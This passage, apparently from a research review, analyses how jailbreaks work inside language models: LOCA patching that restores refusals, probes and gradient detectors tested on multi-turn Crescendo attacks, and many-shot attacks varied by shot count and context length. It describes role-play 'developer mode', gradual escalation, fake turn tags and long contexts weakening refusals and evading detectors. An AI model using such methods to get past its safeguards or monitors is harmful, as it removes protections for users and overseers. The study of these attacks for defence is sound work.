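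A single schema can keep roles separate only if they come in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues had to split the name-completion data in two because some prompts mention the recipient first and others second. One schema would have put both names into the same span and mixed their signals. The order varies far more in conversations, where one user may ask for background before giving a reason and another may do the reverse.

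A schema also treats every token in a span alike. If a 300-token reply counts as one position, opposite effects within the reply can cancel again, as −0.1 and 0.5 partly did above. In a many-shot prompt, giving each question and answer its own span requires every prompt to have the same number of shots. One large span for all the shots removes that requirement, but using one means assuming that the third and ninetieth shots have the same effect, which a researcher would want to test.

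### How LOCA pairs the tokens

Kumar and Ahuja designed their method, LOCA (for "local, causal"), for a refused request and a jailbreak of any format. To explain why a particular jailbreak worked, they look for the smallest set of changes to its activations that restores the refusal. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to study jailbreaks one at a time. Its probes predicted the success of familiar attack types with at least 70% accuracy, but in most models they often did worse than guessing on a type left out of training.

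LOCA divides each prompt into three parts:

1. The system tokens at the start have the same activations in both prompts, so LOCA ignores them.
2. The request tokens differ in number. LOCA stretches the direct request to the jailbreak's length by repeating activations, or shortens it by skipping some.
3. The post-instruction tokens are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one.

Here is what the second step does to a harmless pair, "Suggest a warm soup" and "As a chef, suggest a warm soup", if each word and the comma take one token:

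| Target token | Reference token after stretching | Match by content |
|---|---|---|
| As | Suggest | none |
| a | Suggest | none |
| chef | a | none |
| , | a | none |
| suggest | warm | Suggest |
| a | warm | a |
| warm | soup | warm |
| soup | soup | soup |

The target contains the whole request, but only "soup" is paired with its own counterpart. In longer jailbreaks, each request token has to cover many more positions. One of Kumar and Ahuja's case studies uses a jailbreak of roughly 600 tokens, so each token of a 20-token request would supply the activations for about 30 positions. They call the scheme arbitrary and justify it by its results.

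### How LOCA chooses a patch

LOCA changes an activation along one direction at a time, whereas replacing the whole activation would change many kinds of information at once. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often interpret a direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

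For each jailbreak token *i* and each direction **v**, LOCA predicts the effect of a patch:

$$d(i,\mathbf{v}) = \left[\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}_o \,\|\, \mathbf{p}_j)^\top \mathbf{v}\right]\;\left(\mathbf{h}_{o,\mathcal{M}(i)} - \mathbf{h}_{j,i}\right)^\top \mathbf{v}$$

- **p**_o and **p**_j are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible first token of its answer, after the original request and after the jailbreak.
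- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart these two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical.
- **h**_{j,i} is the jailbreak's activation at token *i*, and 𝓜(*i*) is the position in the original request that the matching scheme assigns to that token.
- The first bracket is a slope. It gives the change in the divergence when the activation moves one unit along **v**.
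- The second bracket is the distance that the patch would move the activation along **v**.

Suppose the slope is −0.8, and the activation measures 2.0 along **v** in the original request but 0.5 in the jailbreak. The patch would raise the jailbreak's value by 1.5, so the predicted change in the divergence is −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2. If both prompts had the same value along a direction, the predicted change would be 0, however steep the slope.

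LOCA then works in a loop:

1. Compute *d* for every token and direction, and take the pair with the most negative value.
2. At that token, replace the jailbreak's value along that direction with the value from the matched token. In the example, 0.5 becomes 2.0 and the rest of the activation stays as it was.
3. Run the later layers again to get new probabilities and new slopes.
4. Repeat until the model refuses or the number of patches reaches a limit, which was 20 in the experiments.

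Step 3 matters because one patch can change what the next should be. The prediction is only a linear estimate, but over 28,000 patches in Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with the actual change was 0.81. The errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer tested, where the most computation remains between the patch and the output.

### About six patches in Llama

Kumar and Ahuja took their prompts from Kirch and colleagues, who rewrote 300 harmful requests in 35 attack styles. The usually cited total of 10,800 attacks includes the 300 unchanged requests. Kumar and Ahuja set aside 20% for testing and kept only the pairs in which the direct request failed and the jailbreak succeeded, according to the HarmBench classifier. This left 225 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 438 for Gemma 3 27B, and the attack styles were unevenly represented. They evaluated 140 of the Gemma pairs to save computation. However,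 they mention only 50 jailbreak requests in the caption to their main results, so the sample used for each average isn't entirely clear.

In Llama, LOCA needed about six patches on average to restore the refusal, or six to eight in the more detailed account of the results. From layer 7 on, it succeeded on every pair within 20 patches. It needed more patches in the other models, about 9 in Gemma 3, 10 in Qwen3 8B and 12 in Gemma 2 2B, mostly in later layers.

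Two earlier methods for finding refusal-related directions in sparse autoencoders often failed even after 20 patches. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both, since neither was built for this task. LOCA also has an advantage because it directly minimises the divergence, one of the measures in the comparison. Their ablation suggests that this objective doesn't fully explain LOCA's better results. In Gemma 2, a version with the same objective that averaged the slopes over all tokens and chose all the patches at once did worse than the full method. Calculating a slope for each token helped, and updating the slopes after every patch helped further.

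The tokens that LOCA patched varied with layer depth. In Llama, they were mostly request tokens at layer 3, with no strong pattern at layer 7. At layer 15, they were more often post-instruction tokens, though some were still request tokens. The patches also shifted from words to punctuation, partly because Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation. These results are consistent with a model that computes from the request whether to refuse and then gathers the result near the end of the prompt. The arbitrary matching therefore matters most in the early layers, because later patches often fall on template tokens that have true counterparts.

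In Kumar and Ahuja's case study, a role-play jailbreak tells the model it is in a special developer mode. Two patches at layer 11 restored the refusal. One patch, at a template token, raised a direction that responds to harmful requests, and the other, at a punctuation mark, lowered a direction that responds to requests for code. They conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a signal of harm and made the request look like ordinary programming. The explanation at layer 3 took five patches and was less clear. The fifth patch raised a direction linked to harmless questions, and they suspect they misread what that direction represents.

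### Why random matching works as well

Kumar and Ahuja also paired the request tokens in Llama by matching each jailbreak token to the original token with the most similar activation, and separately by matching them at random. Both methods worked about as well as stretching. They find the random result counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens of the original request have activations in the same "safety" subspace, meaning a small set of shared directions. If so, patching from any of these tokens could work.

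A simpler reading of this result is that the patches carry a general signal, such as "this is harmful" or "refuse", which works at almost any position. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each patch restores what the model should have represented at that particular position. A general signal is also plausible because each LOCA patch changes an activation along only one direction, so six patches transfer just six numbers, which can hold little of a sentence's meaning.

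Random matching may also benefit from the number of patches LOCA searches. The directions in Llama's autoencoder are numbered past 125,000, so with 600 tokens LOCA can choose from about 75 million patches at each step. It may find a useful one even when the matching is poor.

All three schemes in the ablation kept the one-to-one match between post-instruction tokens, so it provides weaker evidence about the later layers, where LOCA often patches those tokens. All three also used activations from the same refused request, so shuffling its tokens tests whether position matters, but not whether the request's content matters. The result therefore fits both the paper's hypothesis and the general-signal reading.

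Changing the reference prompt would separate them. The experimenter would find the patches with the original request, hold the chosen tokens and directions fixed, and then take the values from other prompts:

| Source of the patched values | If this request's content matters | If any refused request carries the signal | If it is enough to weaken the jailbreak's own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |
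| A refused request on an unrelated topic | Refusal returns less often | Refusal returns as often | Refusal returns as often |
| A harmless request of the same length | Refusal rarely returns | Refusal rarely returns | Refusal returns as often |

The last column is needed because some patches, like the one that lowered the code direction, remove something from the jailbreak, and a harmless request might remove it equally well. Holding the patches fixed stops the search from finding a new route for each reference prompt.

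Wessel's experiment is a good model for this test. The task is to learn from three-token examples whether the third token repeats the first or the second. Wessel copied activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, matching positions by their role in the pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised accuracy on the first rule from 17% to 88%. Wessel then used reference prompts with the same rule but entirely different tokens to test whether the patches carried the rule or the particular tokens.

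For the heads that apply the rule, this change made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy reached 83% either way. About two thirds of the improvement remained in Gemma and about half in Qwen3 4B. The signal was general in Llama and partly tied to specific tokens in the others, so a jailbreak experiment could also find a mixture of general and token-specific signals. Wessel's task had an advantage over refusal because activations from the two rules made the same prompt produce two different answers, whereas refusals of two different requests may both start with "I".

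### What the first token misses

In LOCA's main results, "refusal" means that the patched jailbreak run has the same most likely first token as the original request. This measure fails when both answers would start with the same word without patching. Kumar and Ahuja found this in 102 of 1,018 eligible pairs in Llama (10%) and 82 of 1,504 in Gemma 2 (5.5%), concentrated in a few attack styles.

They describe two such cases. In one, the jailbreak asks for two answers, and the model refuses in the first answer and complies in the second. In the other, the jailbreak asks for several pieces of writing numbered in Roman numerals, so the harmful answer and the refusal both start with "I", which is a numeral in the answer and a pronoun in the refusal. In both cases the divergence is small from the start, so LOCA has almost nothing to minimise, and the measure can count a harmful answer as a refusal.

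Kumar and Ahuja also generated full answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks and had the HarmBench classifier judge them. LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than the earlier methods at every layer tested. But they generated these answers after all 20 patches, so the check doesn't show that six are enough to produce a full refusal. The classifier only decides whether an answer is harmful, so it would also count garbled text from a damaged model as harmless. A stronger check would be to generate answers right after the patch that first restores the refusal token and have someone read them.

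The prompts also limit what researchers can learn from LOCA about the four families of jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues include encoded requests and a format with five invented dialogues before the question, but many-shot attacks use hundreds. They wrote one set of prompts for all models, so it can't contain conversations built on the target model's own replies. LOCA's matching scheme doesn't account for such replies either. It treats everything between the system tokens and the final template tokens as one request, so applied to a conversation, it would stretch the direct question across both the user's messages and the model's answers.

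## How are multi-turn jailbreaks compared with a direct request?

A multi-turn jailbreak and its direct request share few tokens, but a researcher can compare them by adding the same answer after both and reading activations only at the answer's tokens. The model processes the added answer as if it had just written it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used this method on their five Crescendo conversations.

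The conversation about Chartres cathedral ends with "Who paid for it?" and a reply. A researcher can run the model on that reply twice, once after the rest of the conversation and once after the single question "Who paid for the cathedral at Chartres?" Each token of the reply is the same in both runs, so its activations can differ only because of the text before the reply. This restores token-by-token matching for the reply, though not for the prompts.

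### Keeping the last *k* turns

Write a conversation as a series of user messages and replies, *p*₁, *r*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *r*ₙ, where *r*ₙ is the final answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep only the most recent turns and define the activations they read as

$$\mathcal{R}(k, \mathcal{M}, \ell) = \mathcal{M}^{(\ell)}(x_k)[T_{r_n}]$$

- *k* is the number of most recent message–reply pairs in the input, including the final pair.
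- *x*ₖ is the text of those pairs, joined in order so that it ends with the final answer.
- 𝓜^(ℓ) gives the activations of model 𝓜 at layer ℓ.
- *T* with the subscript *r*ₙ is the set of positions that the final answer occupies, so the brackets discard all other activations.

The Chartres conversation has three turns. With *k* = 1, the input is "Who paid for it?" and the final reply. With *k* = 2, the input also includes the previous turn, about how long construction took, and with *k* = 3 it is the whole conversation. The direct request needs a separate run that puts it before the same final reply, because even at *k* = 1 the model reads the mild last message.

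### What the probes found

Bullwinkel and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without a defence called circuit breakers. The defence trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text at right angles to the original ones, which disrupts the harmful answer. In the defence's original tests, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the defended model and 64.2% against the original. The automated judges did not always agree with the researchers about what counted as a success, so the researchers manually ran the five conversations that they studied closely.

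They trained one probe per model on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn request-answer pairs, with each answer token as one training example. The probes reached test accuracies of 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the defended one. The researchers then measured the share of tokens in each jailbreak's final answer that the probe classified as harmful. In an invented example, if the probe flagged 150 of an answer's 200 tokens at *k* = 1 but only 40 at *k* = 3, the share would fall from 75% to 20%.

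This share fell as *k* grew in both models. The drop from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 was steep in every conversation except one about firearms, which the researchers suspect was unlike the probe's harmful training examples. Replacing the history with the direct request, while keeping the same answer, consistently raised the share. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model may keep complying because no single message is explicitly harmful, so its activations stay in a region typical of harmless text.

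The probe accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper describes a random split of the token vectors, so tokens from one answer could be in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier. The harmful and harmless examples also came from the datasets used to train the circuit breakers. That training pushes the two groups apart in the defended model, so a probe should separate them easily. Neither accuracy measures how the probe performs on conversations.

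### Merging the history and masking the replies

Truncation removes user messages and model replies together. Two further manipulations separate some of what they contribute.

The first is the merging described earlier, which tests whether it matters that the model appears to have written the replies. Merging hardly changed the probe results. When the defended model wrote new answers to the merged prompts, four of the five jailbreaks still worked, but it refused the firearms prompt.

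That refusal points to a limit of fixed answers. The probe takes its reading on a harmful answer already in the input, but whether a model refuses depends on how it begins its own answer. The probe can therefore give similar readings on a fixed answer in two runs even if the model would have written that answer in only one of them. Such a study also needs to report what the model writes by itself.

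The second manipulation masks the model's earlier replies so that the final answer cannot attend to them. Unlike deleting the replies, masking keeps their tokens in the input, so the answer's position doesn't change. In some conversations, masking raised the share of tokens flagged as harmful, which suggests that the model's own replies had helped make the answer look harmless. In others it had much less effect, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages mattered more there.

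Even if the mask has only a small effect, the earlier replies may still influence the final answer. The paper describes the mask as blocking attention between those replies and the final answer. If later user messages could still attend to the replies, they could pass the information on. In the Chartres conversation, the activation at "it" may already contain "cathedral" from an earlier reply, and the final answer can still attend to that activation.

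| Manipulation | What comes before the fixed answer | What it is meant to test | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | "Who paid for it?" | Effect of the earlier turns | Length, and "it" no longer refers to anything |
| Merged history | All earlier text in one user message | Effect of the model's apparent authorship | The user now seems to be pasting in a conversation |
| Masked replies | All earlier text, with the replies hidden from the answer | Effect of the model's own replies | Attention moves to the remaining tokens |
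| Direct request | "Who paid for the cathedral at Chartres?" | Effect of the whole conversation | Length, wording, and how well the answer fits the question |

### Other explanations for the drop

The fixed answer fits the conversation that produced it, but it may be an unnatural answer to the direct request. A direct question about who paid for the cathedral calls for the same answer as the conversation does. In a jailbreak, however, the direct request is explicit and the model would normally refuse it, so forcing the harmful answer after that request gives the model text it would almost never have written there.

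This also makes the direct run resemble the probe's harmful training examples, in which a harmful answer follows a single request. Attention carries information from the request into the answer's activations, so the probe may partly be detecting explicit wording in the request. Putting a harmless answer after the explicit request would test this. If the probe also flagged the harmless answer's tokens, it would be responding to the request at least as much as to the answer.

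With truncation, going from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 adds harmless-looking content, but it also adds length and can make the last message intelligible. For example, "Who paid for it?" is an odd way to start a conversation, but it is much less odd after a turn about construction. The steepest drop usually came at this step, so some of it could be because the last message made sense again. Rewriting that message to make sense alone would remove the difference in intelligibility, but the new version would have to be as mild as the original.

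The probes may also react to the conversation format itself, since they were trained only on single exchanges. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing types of probe did not work well on inputs much longer than those in training. Handling longer inputs took new probe designs, and broad generalisation also required more varied training data. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to stop models from leaking private information, also reports that probes designed for single prompts do not transfer directly to conversations. A probe could therefore miss harmful content in a long conversation even if the conversation contained no jailbreak.

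Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know how far the probes capture the model's own notion of harmfulness and how far they capture some other difference between the training data and the Crescendo conversations. They still conclude that defences developed on single prompts may not generalise to conversations. That conclusion holds in either case, because a probe that fails on conversations is a poor defence whatever the reason. But the claim that Crescendo works by making harmful content look harmless to the model depends on the probes capturing the model's own notion of harmfulness.

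A harmless conversation of equal length would help decide between them, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices describe one. The researcher could take a conversation about cathedrals with as many turns and tokens as the jailbreak, then add the direct request and the fixed harmful answer. If the probe flagged few of the answer's tokens, a preceding conversation would be enough to produce the drop. If it flagged nearly all of them, the drop would have to come from the content of the jailbreak's turns, including its mild last message.

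### An unrelated question in the same conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, also fixed the answer and varied the conversation before it, a control that would suit jailbreaks well. They asked factual yes/no questions, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and read the activation at that one token. A classifier trained on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, scored how factual the model represented each answer to be.

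For each question *q*, they subtracted the score of the false answer *a*⁻ from that of the true answer *a*⁺, and then added up the differences:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right]$$

Here *φ* is the classifier's score. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation reverses the two scores, the question adds −3.

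Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it makes claims about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions related to the conversation, the margin became negative, meaning the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones. On general questions, the margin stayed roughly the same. Both kinds of question followed the same long conversation, so length and format alone can't explain the reversal.

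The model's accuracy on these questions changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, it fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The separation wasn't perfect, since accuracy on questions about the model's own identity also fell, from 90% to 63.3%.

The equivalent control for a jailbreak would be to place an unrelated harmful request, with its own fixed answer, after the Crescendo conversation. If the probe still flagged the unrelated answer but no longer flagged the conversation's own answer, length and format would be unlikely to explain the drop. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run this test.

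The control can also show that a method has stopped working. Lampinen and colleagues tried another way of finding a factuality direction, one that needs no labelled answers. After a long conversation, this method was not consistently reliable even on general questions, so a change on the conversation's own topic would have been hard to interpret.

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies and found changes similar to those from the replayed script. This suggests that control conversations can use scripted replies instead of the model's own, but the comparison covered only one conversation.

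Stories on similar themes had much weaker effects than conversations. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model adapting to the role it is playing. That seems to conflict with the finding that merging a Crescendo conversation into one user message made almost no difference. But the two studies measured different properties in different models, and a story differs from a conversation in more than who appears to be speaking, so it would be premature to assume that roles don't matter in jailbreaks.

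In their factuality experiments, Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed little change. They also read the activations after the model had received the answer, so they could not establish that the changed representations cause different answers.

### Does the order of the turns matter, or only their number?

A long conversation may weaken a model's refusals simply because it is long, and the same may be true of a many-shot prompt. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) call this the accumulation hypothesis in *SoK*, a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks. Their alternative, the organisation hypothesis, is that success depends on how the attacker arranges the harmful aim across the turns. They tested both hypotheses by measuring how often attacks succeeded and did not examine activations.

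Their first experiment presented the same harmful requests in three ways: once, repeatedly with new wording after each refusal, and gradually through related topics. The multi-turn versions allowed up to ten turns or attempts. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if any answer within the limit passed the judge's threshold.

| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
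|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Asked repeatedly | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Approached gradually | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition helped only a little, although it gave the attacker several chances to get a harmful answer to the full request. However, the two kinds of conversation had the same number of turns but not necessarily the same number of tokens. A refusal is often a sentence or two, while a helpful answer can fill a page, so the gradual conversations probably contained more text. Repetition also isn't a neutral way to fill a conversation, because earlier refusals in the context may make the next refusal more likely.

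In the second experiment, Li and colleagues addressed some of this by varying the questions before the final request while keeping the number of turns the same. They asked questions in a planned order of increasing sensitivity, asked questions of mixed sensitivity in a disordered sequence, or reused mild questions throughout. On Llama-3, the planned order succeeded 82% of the time, the disordered one 48% and the mild questions 46%.

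Li and colleagues report that the planned order did best across all seven models, but their figures include ties. On Mistral, the planned and disordered sequences both reached 100%. On the two Vicuna models, the mild questions did as well as the planned order, at 96% and 100%, while the disordered sequence succeeded less than 30% of the time. Success rates this close to 100% leave little room for one method to beat another. The planned and mild conversations also have identical mean harmfulness scores on both Vicuna models, and Li and colleagues don't explain why.

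The results suggest that the organisation of the messages matters on several models, but they don't rule out an effect from accumulated text. They also suggest a better reference conversation for activation studies. A researcher could keep the same messages and replies, change only their order, and measure activations on the same final answer after both versions. Both would then have the same amount of text and the same vocabulary. This would only work if the messages made sense in either order, which excludes conversations where each message refers back to the last reply.

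### Choosing harmless conversations to compare against

Matching the number of turns can reveal that a measure tracks something other than harm. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared 750 conversations that escalated towards harmful requests with 132 harmless ones, all with three user messages. The harmless conversations scored higher on a measure of how far a conversation drifts from its first message, because ordinary users change the subject more. Without the harmless conversations for comparison, drift might have seemed to be a sign of the attack.

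Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a different signal against several sets of conversations. They used GradSafe, a detector for single prompts that works with gradients instead of activations. It appends a compliant opening such as "Sure" to a prompt and calculates how the model's loss on that opening would respond to small changes in its parameters. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector compares each new gradient with an average from known harmful prompts:

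$$S(x) = \cos\left(\nabla_{\theta_S} \mathcal{L}(x \oplus t,\, t),\; \mathbf{g}_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *t* is the compliant opening, ⊕ joins them, and 𝓛 is the loss on *t*. *θ*_S is a selected set of safety-related parameters, and **g** is the average gradient from known harmful prompts. A score near 1 means the two gradients point in almost the same direction.

To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of *W* consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. With *W* = 1, this means scoring each message alone. They also scored all the user messages together as one text. They did not give the detector the model's replies.

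The results are reported as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is chance. With *W* = 3 on Llama 3.1 8B, 537 jailbreaks written by people had an AUC of 0.98 against 183 synthetic harmless conversations. The AUC was 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

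The synthetic conversations were polished, and most had only two turns, so this gap reflects differences in both realism and length. The real sample matched the jailbreaks' distribution of turn counts. Sheta and colleagues left some jailbreak attempts in the real sample as part of ordinary traffic, which would have made the detector look somewhat worse than it was.

Against the real conversations, adding context lowered the AUC from 0.81 for single messages to 0.74 for the full history. Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to harmless messages pulling the combined gradient away from the harmful average.

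Dilution can't fully explain the Crescendo results. On 149 successful automated Crescendo attacks, the AUC was already 0.50 for single messages, where the detector had no other text to dilute the signal. It fell to 0.31 with windows of three messages. The single-message result supports part of Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation, that the messages in these conversations are not explicitly harmful.

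The AUCs below 0.5 are harder to interpret because the harmless conversations no longer matched the attacks in length. The successful Crescendo conversations averaged about three user messages, and 63% of the harmless conversations were longer than that. The detector keeps each conversation's highest score, so longer conversations have more chances to produce a high one. This could push the AUC below 0.5 even if individual Crescendo messages scored no lower than ordinary ones. Scoring the full history gives each conversation only one score and still produced an AUC of 0.32, so this isn't the only reason. A new harmless sample matched to the Crescendo conversations would show how much of the effect remains.

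Dilution also doesn't explain the results on a second model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the human-written jailbreaks, the full history had the highest AUC, 0.59, compared with 0.56 for single messages. A more direct test would be to take one harmful message, add unrelated harmless messages one at a time, and see whether the score falls.

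## How is the effect of many demonstrations separated from the effect of a long context?

Each demonstration in a many-shot jailbreak gives the model more evidence that the assistant in this conversation answers harmful questions. It also makes the prompt longer, moves the final request further from the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start), and makes the request a smaller share of the text. Any of these changes could weaken refusal, and comparing the jailbreak with the direct request doesn't show which ones did.

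Suppose a 30-token request follows 64 shots of 150 tokens each. The request is 30 of 9,630 tokens, so an attention head that spread its attention evenly would give it about 0.3%. Real heads are more selective. By the softmax formula, a head that scores each request token 5 points above every other token would give the request 79% of its attention after 8 shots and 32% after 64. The loss of attention therefore depends on the head as well as the length, and a researcher has to measure it.

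### Changing only the number of shots

In a dose-response design, the researcher keeps the final request fixed and varies only the number of shots before it. The curve can show whether the effect builds gradually, levels off or appears suddenly. But evidence, length, distance and dilution all grow with the shot count, so the curve alone doesn't identify the cause.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 target questions with 0 to 48 shots. Each longer context contained the shorter one plus new question-answer pairs, so differences in results between shot counts came from the added pairs and not from a new random selection.

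The success rate is a poor measure for such a curve because it can stay at zero over a wide range of shot counts. Ackerman and Panickssery instead measured how likely the model found a fixed jailbroken answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, the average negative log-likelihood per token is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p\left(y_t \mid C_n, x, y_{<t}\right)$$

where *C*ₙ is the context of *n* shots, *x* is the request and *y*ₜ is the answer's token at position *t*. A lower value means a more likely answer. Suppose the value for a 20-token answer falls from 1.2 after 4 shots to 1.0 after 32. The probability of the whole answer rises from e⁻²⁴ to e⁻²⁰, which makes it about 55 times as likely. The model might still refuse every time, so the success rate would be zero at both shot counts, but the likelihood would already have moved.

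Ackerman and Panickssery then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this value against the logarithm of the shot count. The intercept measures the model's resistance at the start, and the slope measures how much each doubling of the shots weakens it. Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning against the attack changes only the intercept, but they found that it also flattened the slope.

Extending the line beyond the data is risky. For one dataset, they estimated that jailbreaks begin when the value falls to about 1.0, and that their fine-tuned model would reach this level at around 256 shots. Their rounded slope for that model is −0.011 ± 0.002 and the intercept is 0.10, which puts the crossing anywhere between about 200 and 2,200 shots. Their context window of 8,192 tokens was too short to check the projection, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model on up to 128,000 tokens, so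 it can be checked.

Kim and colleagues object to using likelihood to measure attack success. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood kept falling while the success rate stayed near zero at most shot counts, so a falling curve does not mean that the model is about to comply. They also point out that the value tends to fall as any context grows longer, so part of the drop may be unrelated to jailbreaking. Scoring the same answer after equally long harmless shots would measure that part, and scoring a fixed refusal in each context would show whether refusals also become more likely.

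Another comparison by Ackerman and Panickssery is better evidence that length isn't the only cause. They replaced the real tags that mark the user's and the assistant's turns with made-up ones, as an attacker would have to do if the model's host removed real tags from user input. The demonstrations then looked like text inside the user's message rather than the model's own earlier answers. At the maximum shot count, this eliminated jailbreaks on three of the four datasets, although the demonstrations were the same and the prompt was about as long. The tags mattered much more here than in the Crescendo conversations, where removing them hardly changed the probe results.

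### What the drift study measured

Chen and colleagues applied the dose-response design to activations. Their plots show the activation at the last token moving from the harmful side to the harmless side as the number of shots rises from 1 to 16. They found the axes for these plots by running principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, on a balanced set of isolated harmful and harmless prompts. They fitted the axes before adding any shots, so the shots could not influence them.

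This precaution doesn't rule out an effect of length. Sixteen shots of any kind might move the last token's activation along the plot's two axes. The obvious control is the same request after 1 to 16 harmless shots of equal length, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. If the request drifted just as far after harmless shots, the drift would be a general effect of preceding dialogue. If it drifted less, that would suggest that harmful demonstrations have an additional effect.

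They describe the drift as a sum in which each shot adds a small, consistent step. If so, going from 8 to 16 shots should move the activation eight times as far as going from 1 to 2. The clusters appear in the right order, but they would also do so if each new shot added less than the one before.

How the drift relates to behaviour is also unclear. Chen and colleagues plot activations for 1 to 16 shots but report success rates only for 32 to 256. The success rates are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate is 39.5% at 32 shots in the main results, but in the test of longer contexts it rises from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 shots. For Llama, the rate is 63.5% at 32 shots in the main results, but in the other test the same figure is a peak at 64 shots.

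### Does the drift amount to fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues argue that reading *N* harmful demonstrations has the same effect on the model as briefly training it on them. They approximate the change in the request's activation *Z* as

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\eta\, J_x\, \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

Here *J*ₓ measures how *Z* responds to small changes in the model's weights, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on demonstration *i*, and *η* is a learning rate. The product −*ηJ*ₓ*g*ᵢ is the shift in *Z* that one small training step on that demonstration would cause.

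The derivation assumes much of what it is supposed to prove. It defines the activation after *N* demonstrations as the activation of a model whose weights have already taken a training step on those demonstrations, then works out what follows from that definition. Earlier work shows that the effect of a context on an MLP can be rewritten as a small change to its weights. This supports part of the idea, but it doesn't establish that the change matches the one from training on harmful answers.

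As written, the formula also doesn't predict the drift, because it divides by *N* and so averages the demonstrations instead of adding them. If every demonstration pushes the activation equally far in the same direction, 16 demonstrations produce the same shift as one, unless the learning rate grows with the number of shots.

The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the formula, but position had a large effect in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. They tested a defence that adds one safety demonstration, a harmful question with a refusal, to the prompt. Without it, the many-shot attack succeeded against Llama 63.5% of the time on one benchmark. The success rate fell to 58.0% with the safety demonstration at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the attack, and 4.2% with it after the final request.

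Chen and colleagues explain the last result as a correction to the request's activation. That can't be right for the request's own tokens, because tokens in these models can't attend to later positions. The demonstration must act on the tokens that come after it, perhaps by making a refusal the most recent answer in the prompt. The comparison between the start and the middle is cleaner, because both prompts contained the same text and had the same length. It suggests that a safety message becomes less effective with distance, so distance from the system prompt could matter too, although none of these studies varied that distance on its own.

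Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is an approximation, and they do not compare the drift with that of a model that has actually been fine-tuned. A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same 16 demonstrations, give it the request with no shots, and measure whether its activation has moved in the same direction as in the many-shot prompt. A second copy fine-tuned on harmless demonstrations would provide the baseline. Until then, implicit fine-tuning remains a hypothesis about the drift.

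### Holding the length fixed

Kim and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and the context length separately. They built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful demonstrations, using longer demonstrations in the smaller sets so that each full set came to about 128,000 tokens. The table gives their success rates for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Number of shots | Tokens per shot | Approximate total length | Attack success rate |
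|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | 8,000 | 2.0% |
| 128 | 256 | 32,000 | 4.4% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 128,000 | 92.0% |
| 512 | 256 | 128,000 | 86.6% |
| 2,048 | 64 | 128,000 | 64.0% |

Among prompts with 128 shots, the longest was by far the most successful. Using more shots did not help at a fixed length of 128,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor.

The conclusion is less certain for other models. At full length, Llama 3.1 70B also had success rates of at least 80% with all three sets, but rates for the other four models in this comparison never exceeded about 14%. A jump that appears only near the longest supported context may occur because the model is starting to break down at that length.

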